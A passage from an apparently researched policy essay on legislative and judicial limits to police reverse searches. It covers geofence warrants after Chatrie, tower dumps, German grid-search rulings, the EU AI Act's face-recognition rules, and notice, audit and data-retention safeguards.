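None of the proposed bans has come close to becoming law. The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and abortion rights groups backed California's version, introduced by Assembly member Mia Bonta, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 793* (2023). It failed after Bonta cancelled its Senate committee hearing that June (CalMatters, *AB 793*). New York's bill was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025), and appears to have lapsed when the session ended. In Minnesota, members of both parties have proposed a ban with an exception for emergencies, CBS News reported.

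### What legislatures have done in 2026

The *Chatrie* decision prompted new calls for legislation. On the day of the ruling, the Policing Project (2026), a group at New York University's law school, said that legislatures were best placed to write detailed rules and should preserve police access for legitimate purposes. Maestro (2026), legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, asked Congress and the states to outlaw geofence and keyword warrants.

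Most of this year's bills predate the decision. The most important in Congress is probably the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would stop the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it in March, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026). The legislation tracker wtfvote.us lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 12 March as its last action (*Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, 2026). Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* (2026) describes a separate federal proposal from April. A third bill, which the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden (2026) announced in February, would add stored communications to the annual public reports on wiretaps.

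Iowa legislators proposed something like Utah's law in February, but a second bill replaced it within days (BillTrack50, *IA HSB743*, 2026). A Colorado bill went further by covering vehicles as well as people. It would have barred government agencies, with some exceptions, from using any database that reveals where someone has been (Colorado General Assembly, *Ban Government Access Historical Location Information Database*, 2026). California failed for the fifth year in a row to regulate licence-plate readers. The latest bill passed the Senate, but the Assembly's majority leader stopped it on the last day of the session (Piedmont Exedra, *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*).

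States have had more success in restricting the companies that sell location data. According to EFF, Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia have enacted new limits, though most of these laws leave significant gaps. In February at least six other states had bills to ban sales of precise location data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Protecting Geolocation Data Emerges as State Privacy Priority* (2026). A ban on sales could do more than a warrant rule to limit agencies' purchases of data, because it takes the data off the market. It would not cover records that companies keep for themselves, which police could still demand.

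### A judge at every step

Several proposals keep Google's three steps but put a judge in charge of each. The most detailed is *Geofence Warrants*, a model state policy that Krishnamurthy, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) wrote at a University of Colorado law clinic at the request of the Center for Democracy & Technology. The table compares it with the Midlothian procedure, Utah's law and Slobogin's proposal.

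| Step | Midlothian, 2019 | Utah | Colorado clinic | Slobogin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warrant | Nothing | Nothing | A subpoena for the number of devices in the fence | Nothing |
| Anonymised list | A warrant | A warrant, with probable cause that evidence lies in the fence | A warrant, with probable cause for the whole area and period | A court order for a narrow fence |
| More data on some devices | An email to Google | Another warrant that lists the devices | A court order, on reasonable grounds to believe the data is relevant and material | Plausible reasons, given to a judge |
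| Names | An email to Google | Probable cause that the device was implicated in a crime | Probable cause that the device belongs to the offender | Plausible reasons, given to a judge |

Slobogin would pair his lower standard with a tighter geofence than Hylton's. He suggests that police in Midlothian should perhaps have asked only for phones inside the credit union within 10 or 15 minutes of the robbery. He also thinks that if probable cause applied only to the place, police could get the first list but never narrow it, which would make the technique useless.

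The lower standards have been harder to defend since June. The clinic borrowed its test for the second step from the Stored Communications Act, and in *Carpenter* the Supreme Court held that an order on that test was not enough for a week of cell-site records. After *Chatrie*, the government can no longer argue that two hours is too short to matter. Slobogin wrote before the ruling, and the Court has not ruled out a lower standard for some kinds of search, but a law would be more likely to survive if it required a warrant at both of the first two steps. Names may be different, because some judges and scholars think that basic account details have no constitutional protection. For names, the clinic's test may be much stricter than the Constitution requires. Hylton asked for three names, and a judge applying the clinic's test might well have approved only Chatrie's.

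The clinic would also allow geofence warrants only for a state's most serious felonies, and only after ordinary methods have failed or seem unlikely to work. Both conditions come from wiretap law. A short list of crimes would prevent warrants like the one over a stolen wood chipper, but it would give bystanders no extra protection in a murder case. Legislatures can also lengthen the list, as Congress has done with the federal wiretap list since 1968. Requiring police to try other methods first has a drawback too, since in Midlothian those methods led police to two innocent people.

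### Asking for less data

The clinic's preliminary count would let a judge know how many devices a geofence covers, which a magistrate can't learn from the map alone. The number would have been 19 in Midlothian and more than 3,000 in Albuquerque. Police could redraw the fence and request new counts until the number fell. But even a small count can be sensitive. A count of one at a private house at 3 a.m. means somebody was probably at home, and police could get it with only a subpoena, which in many places needs no judge's approval.

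A Canadian judge reached a similar conclusion about tower dumps. In 2014, police in Peel, near Toronto, were investigating a series of jewellery robberies and obtained tower dump orders against two phone companies, Rogers and Telus. The orders would have covered more than 40,000 customers and included billing details. The police withdrew the orders after the companies challenged them, but Justice John Sproat still ruled in *R. v. Rogers Communications* (2016) that they were far too broad and violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

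Sproat set out guidelines for future applications. Officers should explain why they need each tower, period and type of record, and show that they can meaningfully review the amount of data they request. They should give the company any details that would let it narrow its search. Where possible, they should ask for a report, such as a list of the numbers of phones that were near several of the robberies, instead of the underlying records.

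That last guideline protects bystanders the most, because the company does the comparison and police never see the phones that were near only one scene. The FBI's second request in Mississippi, which Judge Harris refused, asked for nearly the same thing. If the search happens only when police obtain the data, as *Chatrie* suggests, the Ontario method is an improvement. But it works only for linked crimes, because with a single robbery, like the one in Midlothian, there is nothing to compare. Sproat also left legislators to decide how long police may keep the data they receive.

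### Germany requires a danger first

German police use a method called *Rasterfahndung*, or grid search, in which they check other organisations' records against a profile. Several of the hijackers in the attacks of 11 September 2001 had lived and studied in Hamburg, and after the attacks police across Germany searched for other "sleepers" who might be living quietly as students. In North Rhine-Westphalia, universities, registration offices and the central register of foreigners handed over about 5.2 million records. Police looked for men between 18 and 40 who were current or former students, Muslim, and connected by birth or nationality to certain countries. The search left 11,004 people, or about one for every 470 records. The nationwide federal police file held nearly 32,000 people.

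No sleepers seem to have been found. Even if ten of the 11,004 people on the list had been terrorists, more than 99.9 per cent would have been innocent, because the profile fit many ordinary students.

One of them, a Moroccan student, took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court. In April 2006 it held that police may carry out such a search to prevent a crime only if there is a concrete danger to a very important interest, such as a person's life or the state's security. A danger is concrete if specific facts make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. The general threat that had existed since 2001 was not enough. The court gave weight to the number of people searched who had done nothing to prompt it, and to the risk that the search would stigmatise Muslims. Judge Evelyn Haas dissented, arguing that the ruling left the state largely defenceless against terrorism.

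This rule guards against permanent searches for people who might do something wrong, which American warrant law handles badly. China's platform in Xinjiang would plainly fail it. But the rule covers prevention, and the police in Midlothian were investigating a robbery that had already happened. For past crimes, a separate German statute allows grid searches only if the offence is serious and other methods would be much less likely to succeed.

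In February 2023 the same court considered software that searches the police's own files. Hesse was using a platform built by Palantir thousands of times a year, and Hamburg had passed a similar law but not yet used it. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse's stay in force for a few months with restrictions. It reasoned that analysing records can add to the intrusion of collecting them, because combining them produces new knowledge. The files also held data on witnesses and people who had reported crimes.

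The court held that the required justification depends on which data the software may search and which methods it may use. A simple comparison of a few files needs less justification than an open-ended search for patterns, and software that learns its own criteria needs special safeguards. Where a law allows far-reaching analysis, police need facts pointing to a specific danger to a particularly important interest. Legislatures can set a lower threshold if they narrow the data or the methods.

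This ruling is the closest any high court has come to a rule for the open request, in which police ask software who probably committed a robbery. Under it, a German legislature has to decide in advance whether software may choose the criteria at all, whereas an American judge would have to ask what the query describes. The ruling offers less protection when a legislature writes vague limits, and it does not stop police from accumulating the files. Hesse revised its law that summer and kept the platform.

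### The EU's rules for faces

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats live and recorded footage differently. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition and similar systems in public places, except to find victims of crimes such as kidnapping, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. For these exceptions to apply, a country must pass a law allowing them, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. Police may then use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, not to identify everyone in a crowd. The Act also bans building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, which is how Clearview AI built its database.

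Most reverse searches for a face start with a recorded image, which the Act regulates much less strictly. Police need authorisation within 48 hours to search for a suspect in recorded footage, but not when they use the system for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" on the basis of facts directly linked to the crime. That exemption covers the typical reverse search. Police must still link the search to a specific offence, threat or missing person and record each use, and they may not take a decision that harms someone solely because of the software's output. This last rule, if officers obey it, directly addresses the kind of wrongful arrests made in Florida and Kentucky.

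The rules on recorded footage were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council then backed a new date of 2 December 2027, so the rules probably don't bind police yet. None of these biometric rules covers location data, search terms or a description of someone's clothes.

### Notice, deletion and audits

Most people on a reverse search list never hear about it. Utah requires police to notify only those whose names they obtain, usually within 90 days, and a court can postpone this repeatedly. Under that rule, police in Midlothian would have notified three people out of 19. The company already knows who the others on an anonymised list are, so it could write to them without identifying them to the police, as Google did when it warned Zachary McCoy. The Colorado clinic encourages companies to do this once it no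 longer endangers the investigation. Berlin tried a system in 2018 that let people register a phone number and get a text message if it had turned up in a tower dump. Notice comes after the intrusion, but it gives bystanders a chance to complain, and a right to sue is of little use without it.

Deletion protects people from later searches of the same list. The clinic wants police to destroy data on each device as soon as it drops out of the investigation, while Utah lets them wait until the case is over. Utah's rule is better for defendants because they may need the data. Impossible readings in Jorge Molina's data helped show that police had the wrong man, and a defendant needs the whole list to argue that another phone fits the crime better. The Chicago tower dump order offers a compromise by keeping the remaining data but denying investigators access to it.

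Searches that police run on their own systems need a different check, because no judge or company sees them. Flock's audit logs show that queries can be recorded, but also that officers will type just "investigation" as the reason if the software lets them. A useful rule would require a case number and a written reason, and have someone outside the department review a random sample. If one search in a hundred is improper, even a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper search, but the reviewer could not recognise it from a one-word reason. The German court suggested similar measures in its 2023 decision, with officers writing out their own reasons and data protection officials checking samples.

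Audits can deter officers from looking up a former partner or a protest group, but only where someone punishes the misuse that reviewers find. They do less to prevent a query that follows the rules and returns 200 uninvolved people.

### Keeping no central record

Google's redesign of Location History has limited reverse searches more than any of these laws. It moved the records onto users' phones, so there was no longer a central database through which a careless warrant or a hacker could reach everyone at once. Google also cut the default retention period for location data from 18 months to three, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues note. In effect, police must now have a suspect first and get a warrant for that person's phone to obtain this data.

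It also removed the evidence that solved some crimes, and nobody voted on the change. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Regulating Police Technology* argues that companies like Google now control criminal procedure more than courts do. Google designed the three steps in 2018 and made them irrelevant in 2025, which supports this claim. A company can reverse such a decision as easily as it made it, unless a law prevents it from collecting the data again.

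The clinic expects police to turn to app developers, phone carriers and data brokers. Google's decision to leave location data on users' phones does not apply to them. Carriers could not do the same with tower data, because they have to know which tower a phone is using to connect a call. Brokers have no reason to follow Google, because they sell their central databases.

Carriers and police departments can also limit reverse searches by keeping records for less time. New Hampshire makes police delete plate-reader records within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are already looking for. Officers there can catch a stolen car as it passes, but they cannot look up which cars were near a bank the week before. Norfolk keeps its images for 21 days, which is long enough for most reverse searches. A police department that wanted to solve more burglaries would have a reason to ask for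 longer.
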